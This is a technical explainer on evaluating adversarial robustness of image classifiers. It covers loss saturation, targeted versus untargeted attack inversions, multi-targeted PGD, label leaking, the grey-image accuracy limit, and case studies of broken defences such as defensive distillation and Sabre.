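A targeted attack can miss its target and still cause an error. Suppose a model correctly classifies 100 photographs of cats, and an attacker alters them all to make the model label them "dog". The model labels 30 of the altered images "dog", 45 "cat", and 25 something else. The targeted success rate is 30%, but robust accuracy is 45%, not 70%, because the 25 other errors also count.

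Now suppose an untargeted attack leaves the same model with 50% accuracy. The targeted attack caused 55 errors and the untargeted one only 50, so there is an inversion. Comparing success rates would hide it, because the untargeted attack's rate is 50% and the targeted attack's is 30%.

The evaluator should therefore count any wrong label as a success for both attacks. Even if a paper gives only the rate at which images reached the target label, a rate above the untargeted success rate proves an inversion, provided the inputs and budget match. A lower rate doesn't show whether there was an inversion, because it leaves out images that missed the target but were still misclassified.

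### How an untargeted loss can vanish

An untargeted attack has an easier goal than a targeted one but may use a worse loss. Carlini and colleagues note that many untargeted attacks work by lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, whereas targeted attacks raise its confidence in another. These objectives aren't exact opposites, and on a very confident model an attack can succeed with one and fail with the other.

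A classifier usually converts its raw scores z, also called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The untargeted attacker raises the cross-entropy loss for the correct class, −log p_y. The targeted attacker lowers the same loss for the target, −log p_t. Their slopes with respect to the raw scores are

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y], \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=t]$$

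Suppose the raw scores for a cat photograph are 120 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and −60 for each of the other eight classes. The probability of "dog" is then about 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability of "dog" to zero. It does the same for the other wrong classes and stores the probability of "cat" as exactly 1.

The untargeted loss is −log 1, or zero, and every slope is exactly zero too, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

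The targeted attacker needs the logarithm of a probability that has rounded to zero. Calculating the probability first and its logarithm afterwards gives minus infinity. A stable log-softmax avoids this by working with differences between raw scores:

$$-\log p_t = (z_{\max} - z_t) + \log \sum_j e^{z_j - z_{\max}} = 120 + \log 1 = 120$$

The slopes are 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so every step lowers the score for "cat" relative to "dog". The same formula doesn't help the untargeted attacker, because the correct class has the highest score, so the first term is zero and the loss is still zero.

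The table compares four losses on this photograph, with "dog" as the target.

| Loss | Value | Slope for "cat" | Slope for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy, −log p_y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the target, p_t | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted cross-entropy, −log p_t | 120 | 1 | −1 |
| Untargeted margin, z_y minus the highest other score | 120 | 1 | −1 |

The attacker raises the first two and lowers the others. An untargeted attack can work well here with the margin loss. This loss uses the raw scores directly, so its slopes stay at 1 and −1 however far ahead the correct class is.

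This failure, called loss saturation, does not depend on how close the nearest adversarial example is. If the attacker divides every raw score by 60, every image keeps its label, so the same adversarial examples exist. But the untargeted cross-entropy is now about 0.43, and none of its slopes is zero. An inversion can appear even in a model with only two classes, where both attacks aim for the same label.

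In 32-bit arithmetic, the slopes all become zero once the correct class leads by about 104. In 16-bit arithmetic (half precision), a lead of about 17 is enough. Saturation starts to weaken a 32-bit attack well before 104. With a lead of 20, the slope for the correct class has already rounded to zero, while the slopes for the wrong classes are tiny but still usable. PGD still has a direction to follow, but its steps are no longer chosen to lower the score of the correct class.

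Carlini and Wagner ran targeted attacks on an ordinary MNIST network, applying the same margin formula to probabilities and to raw scores. In one version of the attack, the margin on probabilities succeeded for 80% of images with the easiest target, 44% with a random one and 18% with the hardest. The margin on raw scores always succeeded. A loss based on probabilities can therefore make attacks fail even on a network trained in the usual way.

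Very small gradients weaken an attack less if it uses only their signs. Tramèr and colleagues examined one defence whose designers had left the sign operation out of PGD. At a budget of 0.1, the designers' attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a margin loss. The two losses' success rates usually differ by a few percentage points at most. They say the cross-entropy gradient can be 10⁻⁵ or smaller when a model is confident and as large as 1 when it isn't, whereas the margin gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten.

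### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of loss saturation is defensive distillation, which *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed. It changes the softmax by dividing every raw score by a temperature T:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature spreads the probability over more classes. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for each training image. A handwritten digit might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The defender then trains a second network of the same design on these probabilities, at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 before using the second network.

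The designers hoped this would make the network less sensitive to small changes. They showed mathematically that a higher temperature shrinks the slopes of the probabilities if the raw scores stay the same. The success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

But the network has to learn raw scores about 100 times larger to produce confident probabilities after dividing by 100. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the absolute values of an MNIST network's raw scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. Setting T back to 1 removes the division but leaves the large scores, so the probabilities saturate.

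Distillation had stopped a targeted attack that changes a few pixels at a time, setting each fully on or off. With T at 100, the attack succeeded only 0.45% of the time. Carlini and Wagner divided the raw scores by T again before applying the softmax, followed the gradient of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Their version succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed an average of 4.7% of the pixels. It succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, although this isn't quite a fair comparison because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

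Later that year, their attacks using margins on raw scores succeeded on every image tested, under each of three norms. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could now evade the original defence and proposed a variant.

The failed attack and the successful ones were all targeted, so this isn't an inversion between targeted and untargeted attacks. Comparing those two types might well have missed the problem, because the designers attacked distilled networks by following the slopes of the probabilities themselves, and these slopes vanish for a targeted attack too (second row of the table). A targeted attack avoids saturation only if it uses raw scores or a stable logarithm.

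A transfer attack would have exposed the fault. Carlini and Wagner built high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and found that these also fooled the distilled network. A black-box attacker could therefore succeed where the designers' white-box attack had failed.

### Two defences that fell to targeted losses

Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem in a defence that replaces cross-entropy during training. The designers give each class a fixed point μ_i and train a network g to map each image close to its class's point. The model then picks the class whose point is nearest to the network's output. The designers attacked the model using PGD with the usual untargeted cross-entropy, treating the negative distances as raw scores.

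The highest of these scores was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, an even larger lead than in the cat example. Tramèr and colleagues first divided the scores by a large constant, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. That was already a warning, because rescaling the scores shouldn't make an attack more successful. They then ran a targeted attack on each wrong class i in turn, minimising the squared distance to its point:

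$$L_i(x') = \|g(x') - \mu_i\|_2^2$$

The targeted attack reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031, so the untargeted estimate was at least 23 points too high. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from choosing targets, because the new attack also didn't use softmax. Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying an untargeted margin loss as an exercise but don't report a result.

The other defence has a separate detector for each class, and saturation wasn't the problem there. One version of the model picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the input if that score is low. The designers' untargeted attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, which doesn't guarantee an error because the correct class's score may rise too.

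Tramèr and colleagues found it easier to write a good loss for one target at a time. They raised the target's score relative to the highest other score until the model predicted the target, then raised it further so that the model wouldn't reject the image. With 100 steps for each of the nine targets on CIFAR-10, this attack lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37% at a budget of 8/255. Both figures use a threshold that rejects 5% of unaltered images. Doubling the steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only about another point, so 37% may be fairly close to the true figure.

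### Trying every class in turn

A multi-targeted attack runs a targeted attack on each wrong class and keeps any success. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, showed that it can beat untargeted PGD even when PGD uses a margin loss, which doesn't saturate. They attribute this to the untargeted attack moving toward whichever wrong class is closest at the moment, which may be a class it can never reach.

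Suppose a linear model takes one number as input, and the attacker can change it by any amount δ between −1 and 1. The score for "dog" is 1 − 0.5δ below the score for "cat", and the score for "truck" is 1 + 1.5δ below it. The attacker can't make the model choose "dog", because its score is still 0.5 below that of "cat" when δ is 1, but setting δ to −1 puts the score for "truck" 0.5 above that of "cat".

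If untargeted PGD starts at a positive δ, "dog" is the closer wrong class, so the attack moves up to 1 and gets stuck. If it starts at a negative δ, it moves toward "truck", reaches −1 and succeeds. Each random start has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of two starts succeeds 75% of the time. A multi-targeted attack also uses two runs here, one for each wrong class, but it always succeeds because the run for "truck" moves down from any starting point.

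The multi-targeted attack replaces the single margin loss with one loss for each wrong class t, which the attacker raises:

$$L_t(x') = z_t(x') - z_y(x')$$

If the raw scores are linear across the whole budget, each of these losses is linear too, and PGD with enough steps reaches its maximum. Gowal and colleagues prove that one run per wrong class is then enough to find the worst possible alteration. They also tested a million random linear models with three classes, using two runs per attack. Untargeted PGD found an adversarial example in 96.2% of the cases where one existed, but only 92.4% when just one wrong class was reachable. Robust models tend to have few reachable classes, so untargeted PGD can be less reliable on them.

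Real networks aren't linear, and the advantage depends on how close to linear they are. In the table, PGD and the multi-targeted attack use the same number of gradient steps. The last column counts an image as broken if either attack, or a hybrid of the two, broke it. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Model and budget | Untargeted PGD | Multi-targeted | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
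| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues, 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues, 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |

The inversions on CIFAR-10 are about half a point, far smaller than those caused by saturation. On MNIST the averages are in the expected order. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network is less linear around its test images, so using many random starts helps more than using many targets. Even so, the other attacks broke about three test images, out of 10,000, that untargeted PGD had missed.

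A small improvement in the attack can still change which of two models looks more robust. On ImageNet, a network with extra denoising layers looked more robust than a standard one under untargeted PGD, but the two did equally well under the multi-targeted attack. Both networks had trained on attacks with random targets. Gowal and colleagues suggest that this training left the denoising network with fewer wrong classes that an attack could reach, making them harder for untargeted PGD to find.

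The main drawback of targeting every incorrect class is the amount of computation, which grows with the number of classes. One run per target means 9 runs per image on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results in the table took 1,000 steps from each of 20 random starts for every target, or 180,000 gradient computations per image.

Evaluators can save time by attacking only the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Limited to the top two such classes, the multi-targeted attack beat untargeted PGD on all three ImageNet models that Gowal and colleagues tested, and clearly beat it on three of their four CIFAR-10 models. Both attacks used the same total number of steps.

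### Running the comparison

With ten classes or fewer, it makes sense to target every wrong class. With more, the evaluator can start with the five or ten highest-scoring wrong classes for each image and add a few random ones, in case a low-scoring class is easier to reach than its score suggests. If adding targets keeps increasing the number of misclassified images, the attack was using too few targets.

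The untargeted attack should have as many random starts as there are targets, with the same number of steps in each run. If nine targeted runs beat one untargeted run, the untargeted figure is too high, but the cause may be the extra attempts. Both attacks should also use the same type of loss at first. Comparing targeted and untargeted cross-entropy tests for saturation. Comparing the two margin losses tests whether the untargeted attack is moving toward the wrong class.

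The evaluator records the label each run produced for each image, and counts an image as robust only if it survives every untargeted and targeted run. The inverted inputs are the images that at least one targeted run broke but no untargeted run did. For each of these, it helps to record the correct class's lead and the number of entries in the untargeted gradient that are exactly zero.

| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
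|---|---|---|
| Targeted cross-entropy beats untargeted, but an untargeted margin loss closes the gap | Loss saturation | Use the margin on raw scores, or divide the scores by a constant |
| Targeted margin losses beat the untargeted margin, even with equal numbers of runs | The untargeted attack pursues classes it can't reach | Make the multi-targeted attack the main one |
| The gap closes once both attacks have the same number of runs | Too few random starts | Add starts until accuracy stops falling |
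| Both attacks fail, but a black-box attack succeeds | A fault that affects both losses | Follow the debugging order |

When dividing the raw scores by a constant, the evaluator should choose one that brings the top score's typical lead below 10. The evaluator should apply the division only in the loss and run the final test on the original model.

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that a margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average, but cross-entropy did better on some models. Using cross-entropy for part of each PGD run and a margin loss for the rest lowered robust accuracy by about another point on average. An evaluator who doesn't have the compute for a run on every target can at least try both losses.

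## Comparing step counts, budgets and the unattacked model

A reviewer usually has only the paper and can't rerun its attacks. But papers often report a model's accuracy under one-step and many-step attacks, at several budgets, and without any attack. These numbers have to be consistent with each other, so a reviewer can rule out some combinations just by comparing them.

### Many steps against one

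Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on one-step adversarial examples, then tested it against one-step and multi-step attacks. Their one-step attack is the targeted form of FGSM, aimed at the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The multi-step attacks change each pixel value by 1 per step on the 0–255 scale, taking 5 steps at a budget of 4 and 20 steps at a budget of 16.

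| Attack | No attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps, least likely class | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Many steps, untargeted | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The first two rows are in the expected order and differ by 72 points at a budget of 16. A reader who saw only the first row would think the attack had almost no effect on the network.

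The last two rows show the kind of inversion described in the previous section. At a budget of 16, the targeted attack left 1.5% accuracy and the untargeted one left 23.2%, so the untargeted figure is at least 21.7 points too high. A network without adversarial training had the same problem, with 0.7% accuracy under the targeted attack and 25.9% under the untargeted one.

Comparing two PGD runs with different numbers of steps is a stricter check than comparing PGD with FGSM. If both runs start at the same point, use the same step size and attack a deterministic model, the longer run tries every image that the shorter one tried, so it can do worse only if it discards a successful image it found along the way. If the evaluator shrinks the step size as the number of steps grows, the runs follow different paths, and the longer run is expected but not guaranteed to do at least as well.

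### Attacked against unattacked accuracy

The weakest possible attack returns the input unchanged. It keeps to every budget, so true robust accuracy can never exceed the model's accuracy without an attack:

$$R_{\text{true}}(\varepsilon) \le R(0)$$

Kurakin and colleagues divide a model's accuracy under attack by its accuracy without one, and note that a ratio above 1 would mean the attacker was helping the model. They found such a case when they trained a network on FGSM examples and tested it with FGSM. They trained and tested the other network in their table with a one-step attack that targets the least likely class.

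| Attack used for training and testing | No attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

At a budget of 8, FGSM raised accuracy from 76.6% to 88.7%. An attacker could have left the images alone, so 88.7% overstates the network's robust accuracy by at least 12.1 points. If the attacker chose whichever version of each image fooled the network, accuracy would be between 65.3% (76.6 + 88.7 − 100) and 76.6%. Robust accuracy is probably far lower than even that range, given the results of the many-step attacks in the earlier table.

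Kurakin and colleagues call the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to decide which way to move each colour value, so the altered image contains a trace of that label. Suppose a linear model gives photographs positive scores for "cat" and negative scores for "dog". To lower the score of a cat photograph, FGSM subtracts ε wherever the model's weight is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. It therefore adds the same faint pattern to every cat photograph and the negative of that pattern to every dog photograph. A network that learned to detect the pattern could identify the label without getting any better at recognising animals.

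In a deep network the pattern varies from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believe it is still simple enough to learn. In their experiments, the effect vanished when the attack didn't use the correct label. It also vanished with many-step attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) credits Mądry and colleagues with finding that networks trained on PGD examples don't leak labels.

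The leak can also be too small to show up in average accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the correct label but misclassifies one made from the same original without it. They re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. The attack caused many more than 79 errors, so accuracy still fell below the unattacked figure and nobody had noticed the leak.

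*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes the cause. It reports the effect even when the attack had no access to the true labels, and describes it as a natural result of training on one-step examples. In the paper's networks, moving an image along its own gradient lowered the loss instead of raising it. The two explanations are hard to separate because when a network classifies an image correctly, the predicted label is the true one, and FGSM makes the same altered image from either. For the same reason, Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion to test with the predicted label changes nothing on those images. A many-step attack is a better remedy. Under either explanation, the FGSM figure doesn't measure robustness.

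### The limit at half the pixel range

Some accuracies are impossible whatever the model, as the earlier example of the solid grey image showed. To derive the exact limit, let c be the image with 0.5 at every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every image x

$$\|x - c\|_\infty = \max_j |x_j - 0.5| \le 0.5$$

With a max-norm budget of 0.5, the attacker can therefore turn every test image into c. If a share pₖ of the test images belongs to class k, and the model labels the grey image k with probability qₖ, its accuracy under this attack is

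$$\sum_k p_k q_k \le \max_k p_k$$

For a deterministic model, one of the qₖ is 1 and the rest are 0. Randomness can't raise the limit, because an average of the class shares can't exceed the largest share. With ten equally common classes, the limit is the 10% given earlier. The classes in MNIST's test set aren't quite equal, so the exact limit there is 11.35%, the share of the largest class, the digit 1.

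The same argument works for other norms and scales. On the 0-to-255 scale, the budget is 127.5. Under the ℓ2 norm, every image with n values between 0 and 1 is within 0.5√n of solid grey, which is 14 for MNIST's 784 pixels and about 27.7 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 values.

Robust accuracy is also limited when ε is below 0.5. If two images with different labels differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. The model must give the halfway image a single label, so it can be robust on at most one of the pair. Few photographs from different classes are that close at ordinary budgets, so this limit becomes useful only as ε approaches 0.5.

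When pixels run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 1.0 can replace any image with any other. Accuracy should then be 0%, unless the model gives every possible image the same label. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence from the previous year's conference whose designers reported an attack success rate of about 30% at a budget of 2.5. A budget above 1.0 gives the attacker no extra power, so using one was itself a sign of confusion. The designers also claimed that their classifier resisted an attacker who could rewrite the central 90% of an image, although almost every MNIST digit lies entirely within that area.

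### Sabre

Diallo and Patras (2024) presented Sabre at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference. The defence filters an input's frequencies and reconstructs the input before classification. Carlini re-examined it in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) and found clear signs of gradient masking in Sabre's published results.

According to Carlini's blog post, the paper's chart shows over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. The highest possible accuracy at that budget is about 11%, so the reported figure is at least 48 points too high. The paper also reported that the defended model was 83% accurate without an attack and 94% accurate under one.

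Diallo and Patras replied that accuracy rose under attack because the defence had removed noise from the inputs. Carlini answered that, if so, an attack that returned its input unchanged would be stronger than the ones they had used. Removing noise may be a benefit, but an attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so a model can't be more accurate under the strongest attack than under no attack.

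His answer depends on both accuracies coming from the same model. Sabre's released code takes the attacker's budget as a setting, so a reviewer should also check that the unattacked and attacked tests used the same setting. If they didn't, the two accuracies come from slightly different defences. Comparisons of accuracy at different budgets need the same check. The grey-image limit doesn't, because it holds for any model.

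The published figures showed that the attacks had failed, and the code revealed the cause. The table gives the versions Carlini describes in his blog post.

| Version of the code | Fault in the evaluation | Carlini's one-line change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | BPDA on the whole filter, which didn't need it | Remove BPDA | 0% robust accuracy |
| First revision | No BPDA on a new rounding step, which did need it | Add BPDA to the rounding | Robust accuracy below baseline |
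| Second revision | A line that made the attack fail | Disable that line during the attack | 0% robust accuracy |

BPDA normally repairs a white-box attack, but in the original release it weakened the attack. Without BPDA, the filter's own gradient worked well enough to break the defence completely. An evaluator who adds BPDA should therefore also run the attack without it.

When Carlini reported the fault, Diallo and Patras said that their first code release had been incomplete, and issued a new one. It included a rounding step that their paper hadn't described. They said that such details weren't fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini objected that if the defence needs the rounding, the paper should have described it, and if it doesn't, the defence should have withstood his attack without it.

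The code that Carlini prints rounds pixel values to whole numbers when the attacker's budget is 0.08 or more, and to one decimal place when it is smaller. At MNIST's usual budget of 0.3, every pixel becomes black or white. A change of 0.3 can't push a fully black pixel past 0.5, so the rounding removes it. MNIST digits are mostly black and white already, so the rounding does protect them. That may be why the first revision is the only version in the table for which Carlini doesn't report 0% robust accuracy.

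Diallo and Patras then said that the revision needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. According to Carlini, he emailed them six times in six weeks for the details and asked the conference's chairs to help, without success. He published his paper on 6 May 2024, and they sent new code about three weeks later. It changed about 300 lines, again in ways their paper did not describe, and he broke it the same day. His paper also covers a fourth version.

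Carlini's main complaint is about the reviewers, who could have rejected the paper without running any code, since the comparison with the grey image takes one glance at a chart. But reviewers can make this comparison only if authors report results at such a large budget, rather than stopping at 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

### Drawing and reading an accuracy–budget curve

A curve of robust accuracy against budget combines most of these checks. The evaluator runs one attack on the same model and images at a series of budgets. The series should start at zero and include the budget in the paper's claim, half the pixel range and the full range. Doubling the budget each time keeps the number of runs small. The step size has to grow with the budget so that PGD can still reach the edge of the allowed perturbation.

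Each attack gets its own line, drawn from its separate results. A sound line starts at the unattacked accuracy and never rises. By half the pixel range it has fallen to the largest class's share or below, and at the full range it is at zero. If the line does rise, the evaluator can correct it by carrying successes forward from smaller budgets, as described earlier. With only average accuracies to go on, the corrected value is the lowest one so far:

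$$\hat R(\varepsilon) = \min_{\varepsilon' \le \varepsilon} R(\varepsilon')$$

Under one-step attacks, accuracy often rises slightly as the budget grows. Kurakin and colleagues' undefended network had 27.2% accuracy under the one-step targeted attack at a budget of 8 and 29.5% at 16. The attack always moves every value by the full budget, so at 16 it never tries the images that worked at 8. The 29.5% certainly overstates the network's robustness at 16, but the rise reflects the attack more than the network. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) uses "label leaking" for rises of this kind in adversarially trained networks, so the term has two meanings in the literature.

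*Busting the Paper Ballot* provides a good set of curves for classifiers that decide from a small greyscale image whether a voter has filled in a bubble. The researchers attacked each network on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles, running APGD once with cross-entropy and once with a margin loss. The table gives robust accuracy for three networks trained on clear and borderline marks, with budgets in units of 1/255.

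| Network and loss | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN, cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| SimpleCNN, margin | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, margin | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
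| ResNet-20, margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the three cross-entropy curves reaches zero accuracy at the right-hand end, as it should. VGG-16's curve looks normal up to 64 and then jumps by 45 points. A paper that stopped at 64 would have shown no sign of the problem, though in this case its figures would also have been nearly right. ResNet-20's curve rises almost from the start. Carrying successes forward would lower it to 16.8% at every budget, which is still too high because the margin loss reduces accuracy to zero.

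SimpleCNN's results are the hardest to interpret. Its cross-entropy curve levels off at 50%, which is correct at first. At a budget of 16, the attack has made the model read every blank bubble as filled but hasn't yet changed its reading of any filled bubble. A linear classifier in the same study also stays near 50% from 4 to 32 under both losses, then drops to zero at 64. A flat stretch can therefore mean that one class is much easier to attack than the other, which separate curves for each class would show. From 32 on, SimpleCNN's 50% figure is incorrect. In a separate test with PGD, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step on 498 of 500 filled bubbles and on none of the blank ones, so the cross-entropy attack could not change the model's reading of those 498.

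The curves start at 100% because the researchers attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. Robust accuracy can therefore be higher than unattacked accuracy, which can look like an inversion. For example, ResNet-20 trained on clear marks alone has an unattacked accuracy of 99.98% and a robust accuracy of 100% at a budget of 8, but the two figures come from different sets of images.

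The researchers also tried FGSM, PGD and MIM, a version of PGD with momentum, on ResNet-20 with cross-entropy. On the network in the table, PGD and MIM both left 16.6% accuracy at every budget, including the full range. The researchers noted that an unlimited attack should always reach 0% and concluded that gradient masking had affected every iterative attack. The zero gradients fit this well, since 179 of 1,000 bubbles (17.9%) had a zero gradient at the first step. Without a random start, PGD never changes such an image, however large the budget.

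At the full range, the version trained only on clear marks kept 100% accuracy under PGD, MIM and APGD but fell to 0% under FGSM, the largest inversion possible. Zero gradients alone don't explain this, because FGSM uses the same first gradient as PGD and should have been stuck too. The two implementations probably differed in some other way.

The loss saturation described in the previous section caused the zero gradients. On one image, the raw scores were 49.2 for the correct class and −48.6 for the other. The researchers replaced cross-entropy with a variant of the loss in APGD-DLR. The DLR loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, but there is no third score with two classes, so they kept only the margin. APGD then reached 0% at the full range on all six network types they tested, and none of its curves rose.

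They repaired only APGD and left the other attacks to future work, arguing that APGD usually outperforms them and that running several similar white-box attacks adds little. MIM's 16.6% therefore still comes from a broken attack. They also believed they were the first to see masking in undefended classifiers. That is doubtful, since Carlini and Wagner had found in 2016 that losses based on probabilities could fail on an ordinary MNIST network.

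Accuracy can rise under attack even without bad gradients if the attack ignores later processing steps. The researchers also printed and scanned the altered bubbles, then passed them through a network that removes printing noise. After this, the linear classifier recognised 84.8% of unaltered blank bubbles and 98.4% of those altered with a budget of 4. Before printing, its accuracy at the same budget was 0%. The attack altered the digital image without accounting for the printer, the scanner or the noise removal, which together wiped out its small changes. Accuracy on printed bubbles fell to 22.6% at a budget of 8 and to zero at 16. A fair estimate at the smaller budgets would require an attack that includes those later stages.

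## When the order is right and the evaluation is still wrong

An inversion proves that the stronger attack missed adversarial examples. Results in the right order don't prove that the evaluation is correct, because all the attacks may have missed adversarial examples. Suppose a model keeps 75% accuracy under a black-box attack, 70% under FGSM and 60% under PGD, and its accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows. These results are in the right order, but the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

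The comparison reveals a failure only if the weaker attack succeeds on some input where the stronger one doesn't. That may never happen if both attacks use the same bad loss, or if the weaker attack can only break inputs that almost any attack would break.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient". They think some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest defences, such as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, don't. Croce and Hein report in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that even researchers who tried to follow the checklist could get the evaluation wrong. On 13 of the models they tested, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10% from the published figure.

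### A defence with its results in order

*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) used correctly ordered results to argue that its defence didn't mask gradients. The defence gives each class a prototype, a learned reference point among the features that the network computes in its inner layers. During training, an extra loss pulls each image's features towards the prototype of its own class and away from the others. This was meant to stop a small change to an image from moving its features into another class's region.

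The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, with and without additional training on PGD examples. The transfer attack used images built on VGG-19, a standard network without the defence.

| Attack | Defence alone | Defence with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.45% | 91.89% |
| Transfer, PGD | 76.4% | 88.8% |
| White-box FGSM | 67.7% | 74.9% |
| White-box PGD, 10 steps | 27.2% | 46.7% |

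Mustafa and colleagues compared these results with the signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed. The many-step attack beat the one-step attack, and the white-box attack beat the black-box attack. Accuracy also fell as the budget grew, and reached 0% when the budget was unlimited. They concluded that the defence's robustness didn't come from obfuscated gradients.

Three years later, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compared three attacks on the defence at a budget of 8/255. The original PGD attack left 32.32% accuracy, APGD left 8.16%, and FAB, another of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, left 0.71%. The PGD figure was therefore more than 31 points too high. These attacks probably targeted the version without adversarial training, because 32.32% is closer to the result for the defence alone than to the 46.7%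 with adversarial training, so they may not show how wrong the 46.7% was.

FAB's success also complicates the argument about masking. FAB follows gradients, so the network's gradients did lead to adversarial examples, at least with FAB's objective. An attack can fail for reasons other than masking, so Mustafa and colleagues could have been largely right about masking and still have overestimated the defence's robustness.

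Their comparisons were too easy to pass. The transfer attack lowered the adversarially trained version's accuracy by only 3 points, so almost any white-box attack would have beaten it. In a separate transfer test, images built on the network of Mądry and colleagues lowered accuracy to 71.72%, 17 points below the result for images built on VGG-19. The better substitute clearly helped, but white-box PGD lowered accuracy much further in the same test, to 49.1%. The evaluation included no score-based or label-only attack.

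The white-box attack was weak too. Its ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, cover only half the minimum distance given earlier for PGD with a random start, and beating FGSM doesn't show that ten steps are enough. The paper's results for undefended networks also suggest that the attack was weak. A sound attack should bring an undefended network's accuracy close to zero at this budget, but on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, an undefended network kept 9.6% accuracy under PGD and 6.2% under BIM, which is PGD without the random start.

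Mustafa and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack by adding their new training loss to the attack's loss. It lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 44.75%, which they called a negligible drop. Even this difference is hard to interpret, because they list the adaptive attack's budget as 8/255, slightly more than the standard attack's 0.03. When an adaptive attack hardly improves on a standard one, the defence may be robust, or the evaluator may have adapted the attack badly.

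### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share had been close to zero in 2017 and about a third in 2018. To see whether adaptive evaluations had solved the problem, they chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, and circumvented all of them. The teams behind twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

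The thirteen weren't a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas. They say that they didn't choose which ones to present according to the outcome. Nor did every defence fall to zero. But in each case the published figure was substantially too high, and in several the designers had results that looked reassuring:

| Defence | Reassuring result | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after the new attack |
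|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | Many-step attacks beat FGSM | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Accuracy fell as the budget grew | 57% | Under 5% |
| Mixup inference | The adaptive attack beat the standard one | About 57% | 43.9% |

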